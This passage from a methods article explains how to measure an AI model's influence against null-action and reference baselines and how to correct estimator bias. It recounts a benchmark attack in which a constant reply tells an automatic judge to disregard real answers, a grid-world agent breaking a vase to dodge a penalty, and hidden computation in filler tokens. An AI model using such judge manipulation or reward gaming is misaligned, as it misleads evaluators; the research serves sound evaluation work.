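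This approach doesn't require deciding what counts as doing nothing for a thermostat. But like the shuffled-history control, it doesn't count a fixed habit as influence. He later suggested a "do nothing" token for language models, which would avoid that weakness but would again require defining the null action.

### What could stand for nothing

A language model has no obvious way to do nothing. Treating any particular output as doing nothing involves an assumption about the person or system that receives it.

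| Null action | What the researcher has to assume |
|---|---|
| A reserved token that never occurs in training | The receiver has no particular response to something it has never met |
| The end-of-text marker | The outcome is still measurable, and an empty reply has the same effect as no reply |
| Filler, such as a row of dots | The dots have no effect of their own on what follows |
| A constant reply, such as "OK." | The reply is equally uninformative after every request |
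| A refusal | A user who meets a refusal behaves like one who never asked |

These assumptions can fail in ordinary conversations. "OK." is permission if the user has just asked whether to delete the old backups. An empty reply may look like a fault and make the user try again. After a refusal, a user may rephrase the question or ask another system. A refusal is still the right reference if the practical choice is between answering and refusing, as it often is when a developer wants to know how much harm a dangerous answer adds.

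If a model has to continue from a reserved token, everything it writes afterwards is off-distribution, meaning outside the range of situations it was trained on. As with random tokens, part of any change in the outcome may come from the strange replacement, even though a reserved token looks the most neutral because it has no history of use.

The sequence experiment has a natural null action, the element 0, which contributes a factor of 1 to the rule's product and so leaves it unchanged. But the models would have seen a 0 very rarely, if ever, at the odd positions where they chose the elements.

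With the true rule, it doesn't matter that 0 is unfamiliar to the models. Replacing the model's token with 0 would give the distribution of outcomes that the other 15 factors produce on their own, which would show whether the sequence itself is uneven. But when the models' predictions are used instead of the rule, a prediction made after a 0 might be wrong for reasons unrelated to influence.

### Silent throughout, or silent once

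A researcher also has to decide how long the inaction lasts. The clearest treatment comes from work on side effects, where an agent loses reward for disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_{t+1}$ is from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Their null action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. They compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

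The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent gets a penalty for something it didn't do. With two of the three distance measures, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

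The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. Using it solved the sushi problem, because the person eats in both cases. It failed in a test where the belt carries a vase towards a fall and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a disturbance. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

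The *stepwise inaction baseline* keeps all the agent's actions except the last, which it replaces with doing nothing. If the agent is penalized for rescuing the vase, the penalty comes only once, at the moment of the rescue, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. All the penalties worked in the vase test with this baseline. But to catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues had to run both the actual and baseline versions forward with the agent inactive. Otherwise an agent that placed a vase on the belt would avoid the penalty, because the vase is still whole one step later.

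They also give an example in which the stepwise baseline fails. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. An agent that spills coffee while driving therefore gets no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better null action would be to keep following the road, but choosing it requires knowing the task. Software agents can face the same problem. If an agent stops halfway through moving a database, it may corrupt the files, and a careless deletion then looks harmless by comparison.

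For influence in a conversation, the starting-state baseline compares a user's opinions before and after a month of chats, so it counts any change caused by the news as the model's influence. Comparing with a model that stays silent throughout measures the effect of the whole policy, while replacing one reply measures the effect of that reply, given everything the model wrote before it. If the model writes the later replies, it may restore what the replacement removed, as reasoning models did in the resampling experiments.

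Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect simulator, so they could run both versions of each world. A researcher can't observe the same user under both conditions, and so has to assign users at random to receive either the model's output or the null action, then compare the two groups' averages.

### A default action or the agent's own average

When several agents share a reward, each needs to learn how much it contributed. This problem is called *credit assignment*. Researchers have long measured an agent's contribution by comparing its action with either a null action or an average over what the agent normally does.

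*Difference rewards*, an approach from the early 2000s, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action:

$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the set of all the agents' actions, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the same set without agent $a$, and $c^a$ is the default. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that choosing this default can be problematic. An older alternative, called aristocrat utility, averages over the agent's current policy. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) built its method, COMA, on the same idea. It trains a network, the critic, to estimate the value $Q$ of every combination of actions, and scores each action by

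$$A^a = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big)$$

where $\tau^a$ is what the agent has seen and done so far. The critic can evaluate all the alternatives at once, whereas difference rewards need an extra simulation for each agent.

The two methods give different scores to the sales assistant that recommends the product in half of its conversations. If the default is a reply without a recommendation, recommending the product scores 25 points and not recommending it scores zero. COMA's baseline is the average purchase rate, 17.5%, so recommending the product scores 12.5 points and not recommending it scores −12.5. COMA's scores always average to zero because the method subtracts the agent's own mean. An assistant that always recommends the product therefore scores zero, as it does for effective empowerment.

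*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves a version of the standard result that subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of learning unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own sampled actions. An engineer can therefore choose whichever such baseline makes learning less noisy. But any measure of how much an agent contributed depends on the baseline, so the popularity of averaging in this field is a poor reason to use it for measuring influence.

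Averaging is still widely adopted, according to *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a variant of it. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead uses a default action that evolves. It points out that COMA's average is accurate only if the agent has tried every action often enough in each state. A language model will never meet this condition, because it has about 100,000 possible tokens to choose from after every history.

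### Dots in place of reasoning

The most common null action in language-model research is filler. A chain of thought might help a model because of what the words mean, or because the extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two explanations by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, varying the filler from nothing to the length of the longest chain they had sampled.

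Dots in place of the reasoning never raised accuracy. Real reasoning had raised it from 28% to 43% on a set of algebra problems, so that gain evidently came from the content of the reasoning. With dots, accuracy fell slightly on some sets, which Lanham and colleagues thought might be because long rows of dots were unlike the training data.

*LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* was another largely negative study. A comment on it explained that we should expect this result, because the same meaningless text before every answer can't contain information about any particular question. But the network also computes something at each extra position. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that transformers could do as well with filler as with written reasoning on certain tasks, though the commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, got no benefit on common benchmarks.

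Some newer models do better with filler. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that counting before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems, with no written reasoning. A reader suggested that the model might be reacting to the instructions about filler. The score was 50.4% when the prompt didn't explain the filler, and 51.1% when it called the numbers distractors.

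In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models. This selection shows accuracy after ten worked examples, with no filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
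| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The choice of filler also mattered. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including digits of pi, animal names and random tokens. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm without worked examples helped the most when there were five or ten. Qwen3.5-397B scored about 91% on multiplication, but lists of animals, fruits or colours cut this almost to zero because the model abandoned the short answer format. A researcher who used animal names as the do-nothing baseline would have wrongly attributed this huge drop to the missing reasoning.

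In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what two open models compute over filler. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Filler placed before the question didn't help. The researchers could read intermediate results, such as the age, from the network's internal activity at the filler positions. They also copied the stored activity at those positions from one system of equations into another with a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 35% of pairs, and in 6% it became the other system's answer.

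That is strong evidence that models can do question-specific computation at the dots. Such computation may not explain every gain, since Baherwani and colleagues found a case where filler still helped after they had blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Either way, comparing written reasoning with filler no longer isolates the effect of the reasoning's content in these models. Suppose a model scores 45% when it answers immediately, 51% with filler, and 90% with written reasoning. The reasoning adds 45 points over an immediate answer, but only 39 over filler of the same length.

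Filler also has its own statistics in the training data, which is a problem for content-free prompts too. Dots follow unfinished sentences and ordered numbers appear in lists, so a model has learned what usually comes after each. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the single-fact questions was about 10 points lower with scrambled counting and alphabet sequences than with orderly ones, so adding filler isn't equivalent to adding nothing.

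### Constant replies and automatic judges

When the outcome of a test is a score, a constant reply can serve as the baseline. Many benchmarks use a language model to judge other models' answers. A "null model" that gives the same reply to every instruction isn't responding to any of them, so any credit it receives must come from the reply itself or from the judge.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted such models to AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Replies containing only self-praise or an instruction to choose them won less than 1% of the time, so the judge was sound by this test.

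They then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, and used it to answer every question. It contained an instruction for the judge to disregard the real answers, a fake instruction to output nothing, and two empty answers. The judge tended to pick the first of two identical answers, and the reply exploited this preference to get a high score. Adding an opening string, found by random search on other instructions, raised the score further.

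| Benchmark | Handwritten constant reply | With the optimised opening | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Only the plain replies work as a null action. The crafted reply is an attack, and its score measures the judge's weakness. An output that a human reader would give no credit can still strongly affect software that reads it as an instruction, so whether it counts as doing nothing depends on what receives it.

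These results are from 2024 and used a GPT-4 judge released in 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. A researcher can easily repeat the test on a new judge by submitting several plain constant replies before scoring any real model, and can treat a win rate well above zero as part of the baseline.

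## Checking sampling error and reading references that disagree

Different references often give different scores for the same model, and all of the scores can be correct. For example, suppose the history $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the model outputs $a$, which is also 0 or 1, and the outcome is a success if either is 1. A model that always outputs 1 succeeds every time.

When success is certain, the minimum impact from the shuffled-history control reduces to $\ln(1/s')$, where $s'$ is the success rate when the reference replaces the model.

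| Reference in the model's place | Success rate $s'$ | Minimum impact (nats) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed outputs | 1 | 0 | The benefit of matching the output to the history |
| Random outputs, 0 and 1 equally often | 0.75 | 0.288 | The benefit over noise |
| An untrained model that gives 0 and 1 equally often | 0.75 | 0.288 | The effect of all the training together |
| A pretrained model that also always outputs 1 | 1 | 0 | The effect of fine-tuning |
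| A pretrained model that outputs 1 half the time | 0.75 | 0.288 | The effect of fine-tuning |
| The null output 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | The effect compared with an output that can't help |

Every replayed output is a 1, so moving it to another history changes nothing. The null output never causes a success, so the model gets credit for every success where $x$ is 0. Random outputs produce half of those successes, so against them the model gets credit for only the other half. The two rows for pretrained models describe the same fine-tuned model with different starting points. In one, fine-tuning changed nothing, and in the other, it changed a model that output 0 or 1 at random into one that always outputs 1.

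Since the scores measure different things, it makes no sense to average them or to pick the largest as the most sensitive.

A second model outputs 1 only when $x$ is 0. It also succeeds every time, and it has the same scores as the first model against random outputs and the null output. But half of its outputs are 0, so replaying them succeeds only 75% of the time, and its replay score is 0.288 instead of 0.

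### Patterns across the references

The replay score separates a habit from a response, and comparing against the pretrained model shows what the model learned early and what it learned late. Running the shuffled-history control on the pretrained model too makes the two results easier to interpret together.

| Replay score, fine-tuned model | Score against the pretrained model | Replay score, pretrained model | Likely explanation |
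|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A habit from the corpus |
| Low | High | Low | A habit added by fine-tuning |
| High | Low | High | Responsiveness learned in pretraining |
| High | High | Low | Responsiveness added by fine-tuning |
| High | High | High | Responsiveness from pretraining, plus some other change in fine-tuning |

Scores against random outputs and a null action can be high in every row, so they don't help choose between the explanations. They are still worth calculating first, because if both are low, the model's outputs make little difference to the outcome and there isn't much to explain.

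The table can mislead when different policies lead to the same outcome. Suppose the pretrained model outputs 1 only when $x$ is 0, and fine-tuning makes it always output 1. Both versions always succeed, so the score against the pretrained model is zero, even though the output no longer depends on $x$. The replay scores do show the change, because they fall from 0.288 to 0. Comparing the outputs directly would also show it, because the pretrained model never outputs 1 when $x$ is 1.

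### Why counts give biased scores

A score is high only if it exceeds what sampling error would produce, and for scores calculated from counts this error is partly systematic.

The simplest way to estimate entropy is to count how often each outcome occurred and put those frequencies into the formula. The result is too low on average, because a small sample tends to look more uneven than the distribution it came from. For example, two flips of a fair coin match half the time, and a matching pair gives an estimate of zero. A non-matching pair gives the true value of 0.69 nats, so the estimate averages 0.35 nats.

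Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the estimate is never too high on average, and derive the approximate size of the error:

$$H - \mathbb{E}[\hat H] \approx \frac{K-1}{2N}$$

Here $\hat H$ is the estimate, $K$ is the number of possible outcomes and $N$ is the number of samples. With eight outcomes and 200 samples, as in the 2024 sequence experiment, the error is 0.0175 nats. A model that succeeded 85% of the time on that experiment's easiest task would have a predicted optimisation of 0.03 nats, so this error could matter a good deal.

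The choice of estimator has affected published results. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how much a noun's grammatical gender reveals about the adjectives used with it. With a better estimator, the effect fell from 20.5% to 10.5% of its maximum in Spanish and from 45.3% to 34.8% in Arabic. It remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, so the original finding mostly held, but much of the effect's apparent size came from the original estimation method.

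### When the bias cancels and when it grows

Optimisation, the score from the shuffled-history control, is the difference between two entropies. If we estimate each from 200 samples and all eight outcomes are possible in both, each estimate is too low by about 0.0175 nats, and the errors cancel.

The biases in the two entropies don't cancel if the model makes some outcomes impossible. Paninski (2003) points out in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* that the bias depends on the number of outcomes with non-zero probability. If the live model only produces two of the eight values, its estimated entropy is too low by 0.0025 nats, while the replayed entropy is still too low by 0.0175 nats. Optimisation then comes out 0.015 nats too low.

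Averaging the scores from ten runs of 200 samples reduces noise but not bias. Pooling the counts into 2,000 samples before calculating the entropy cuts the bias by a factor of ten. For replayed outputs, this means pooling the counts for each replayed token separately, since mixing tokens would change the quantity being measured.

Mutual information has a bias in the other direction. Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated it for recordings of nerve cells. For $r$ histories, $s$ outputs and $n$ samples in total, the estimate is too high by about

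$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n}$$

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) illustrates the problem with a made-up insurance portfolio that has three age groups and four claim levels. The true mutual information between age and claim level is 0.0097 nats. With 100 customers, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value.

The bias can be much larger for language models. If a researcher collects 20 random digits from each of 50 prompts, a model that ignores its prompt will appear to have about 0.22 nats of responsiveness. Recording only whether each answer is 7 reduces the bias to about 0.025 nats. Merging outcomes can hide real responsiveness but can't create any, as long as the researcher chooses the categories before seeing the data.

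KL divergence is the most troublesome of these quantities, because both distributions contain errors. If a researcher compares two independent samples from the same distribution, the errors add:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat D_{\mathrm{KL}}] \approx \frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the sample sizes. For eight outcomes and 200 samples on each side, this gives 0.035 nats when the true divergence is zero. The approximation works only if every outcome is common enough to turn up in both samples.

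If the reference sample misses an outcome that the model produced, the estimated divergence is infinite. An outcome with a 1% chance under the reference will be missing from 200 samples about 13% of the time. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) avoids infinite estimates by adding a constant to every reference count, so that no outcome has an estimated probability of zero. The error from the reference sample may then be negative, so it can partly cancel the error from the model's sample.

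Changing the constant from 0.5 to 1 lowers the divergence by more than 0.06 nats if the model produces the missing outcome 10% of the time. Bu and colleagues also prove that no estimator works for every pair of distributions. For example, 200 samples aren't enough to tell whether a reference produces an outcome once in a million draws or once in a billion. If the model produces that outcome half the time, the divergence differs by 3.5 nats between these two cases. The reference therefore often needs many more samples than the model.

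### When a correction isn't enough

Researchers often add $(K-1)/(2N)$ to an estimated entropy, where $K$ is the number of outcomes and $N$ is the number of samples. This is called the Miller–Madow correction, and it works well when $N$ is much larger than $K$. But according to *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015), if $N$ grows only in proportion to $K$, the worst-case error does not shrink to zero, with or without the correction.

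*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives an example from neural networks. When the data contained many repeated observations, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the 0.148 bits by which results varied between training runs. When repeats were scarce, it averaged 3.739 bits and produced negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. Three other, more sophisticated corrections also failed when repeats were scarce, but their values weren't obviously wrong.

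For open models, it is better to calculate the entropy of the next token exactly from the model's probabilities than to estimate it by counting outputs. Estimating the divergence between whole answers still requires sampling, because there are too many possible answers to list, but it doesn't require counting them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several ways to do this.

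The basic method samples answers from the fine-tuned model and averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The estimate has no systematic error, but it is noisy and can be negative. Amini and colleagues' method uses the same sampled answers but calculates the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. Its estimate has no systematic error either, is never negative, and has variance no higher than the basic method's.

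They tested both on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts from an evaluation set. Both gave a divergence of 6.76. With one answer per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the basic method and 0.11 for theirs. A popular alternative, which adds a term that should average zero, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It is also unbiased in principle, but the extra term became very large for a few rare answers to which the original model gave much higher probability than the fine-tuned model did.

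Exact token probabilities don't help when the outcome is a purchase or a changed file. Learned estimators such as EELMA avoid counting but have their own residual bias, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing a reference with itself

The most reliable way to find the noise level is to run the reference policy twice, on separate sets of histories, and treat the first batch as if it came from the model. The true difference is zero, so any score comes from sampling error. Repeating this many times shows how large a score can arise by chance. The batches must be as large as those in the real comparison, because smaller batches produce more noise.

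With eight equally likely outcomes and 200 samples in each batch, the estimated KL divergence will average about 0.035 nats even if there is no influence, and will exceed 0.07 about once in twenty comparisons. A measured impact of 0.05 nats would therefore be weak evidence of influence. Subtracting 0.035 would correct the average but wouldn't make the result more significant.

Ordinary error bars can't replace this check because they show how much a score varies between samples, not how far its average is from the true value. Paninski found that standard confidence intervals can drastically understate the error.

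To check a mutual information score for sampling error, the researcher can shuffle the recorded outputs among the histories and recalculate the score. *Entropy Analysis of Financial Time Series* (2018) notes that any information left after shuffling must come from the limited sample size. *Reducing the Bias of Causality Measures* (2011) describes a correction that subtracts the average score over many shuffles. Unlike the shuffled-history control, shuffling the outputs only rearranges existing records, so it doesn't need a simulator or a live system.

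Shuffling is especially useful for conversations, where the number of possible histories grows quickly. Both of those papers apply it to *transfer entropy*, a measure of influence between sequences that is closely related to directed information. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025) shows that the upward bias for unrelated sequences grows with more categories, shorter sequences and longer histories. A researcher who sorts messages into four types and predicts the next type from the last two messages on each side already has 1,024 combinations to count.

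Sometimes the outputs are long texts that never repeat, so there are no counts to compare. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) instead compares the average features of two sets of texts to decide whether they came from the same model. It estimates the noise level by pooling the two sets and repeatedly splitting them at random. However, some choices of features can make two different distributions look identical.

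*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied this test to commercial services that might have secretly substituted a cheaper model. When small models were stored at lower numerical precision, the test caught the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which was its false-alarm rate. A result of "no difference" from such a test is therefore very weak evidence that the model is unchanged. The paper also found that copies of the same model could differ considerably when run on different software. If the model and its reference run on different systems, the self-comparison should include the same model on both.

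### Temperature, training runs and histories

The sampling temperature can greatly change a score. In the example with $x$ and $a$, suppose the pretrained model gives 1 a probability of 51%. At temperature one, the fine-tuned model scores 0.281 nats against it. At temperature zero, the pretrained model always outputs 1, and the score drops to zero. If the probability were 49% instead, the pretrained model would always output 0 at temperature zero, and the score would be 0.693, so a difference of two percentage points in the reference moves the score from the lowest value in the table to the highest.

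Repeating a prompt at temperature zero also adds no information, so the sample size is then the number of different histories. At other temperatures, the researcher has to calculate probabilities with the same settings used for sampling, because otherwise the average log-ratio isn't the KL divergence of the policy that produced the text. Results at one temperature may not hold at another. Hryszko found, for example, that Mamba2's skew depended strongly on temperature.

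Sampling many answers from one fine-tuned model gives a precise result for that model but little evidence about the training method. To make a claim about the method, the researcher has to repeat the training with different random seeds and treat each trained model as one observation. Five models with 1,000 answers each count as five observations, not 5,000. With five observations, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors on each side of the mean. In Amini and colleagues' experiments, five training runs with the basic divergence estimator produced quite different rewards and divergences, so a single run could easily have misled them.

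Researchers should use histories that the model didn't see in fine-tuning. A model that has memorised the answers to its training prompts will look highly responsive on those prompts, even if it gives every new prompt the same answer. The final measurement should also use only histories that played no part in choosing outcome categories, null actions or constants to add to the counts. If these histories include the model's own text, they should also include text from the reference model, for the reasons shown by the experiments with exchanged texts.

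### Trying several references

Each extra reference adds another chance of mistaking noise for a finding. If the model has no influence and the researcher runs five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The simplest remedy is to choose the reference that fits the question in advance and treat the others as supporting analyses.

When all five matter, the strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 1%. A p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if there is no real difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results. The researcher sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares them with 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and accepts every result up to the last one that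 is below its threshold. With p-values of 0.4%, 1.8%, 2.8%, 20% and 60%, the researcher would accept the first three results, but only the first under the stricter correction.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of how models handle invented languages, uses this method for p-values from random shuffles. Some of these p-values were already the lowest that the number of shuffles allowed. With 999 shuffles, for example, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1%, so a researcher making hundreds of comparisons needs more shuffles.

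### What to report

Readers can't interpret an influence score without knowing how the researcher produced it. A report should state:

- the outcome, its categories and the time of measurement
- the exact reference policy, including which random tokens, checkpoint or null action it used
- the number and source of the histories, and whether the model had seen them in training
- the sampling settings for the model and the reference
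- the formula and its units, the order of the distributions in any KL divergence, and any correction or added constant
- the numbers of possible outcomes, samples and separately trained models
- the scores from comparing the reference with itself
- every reference that the researcher tried, including those that showed no effect
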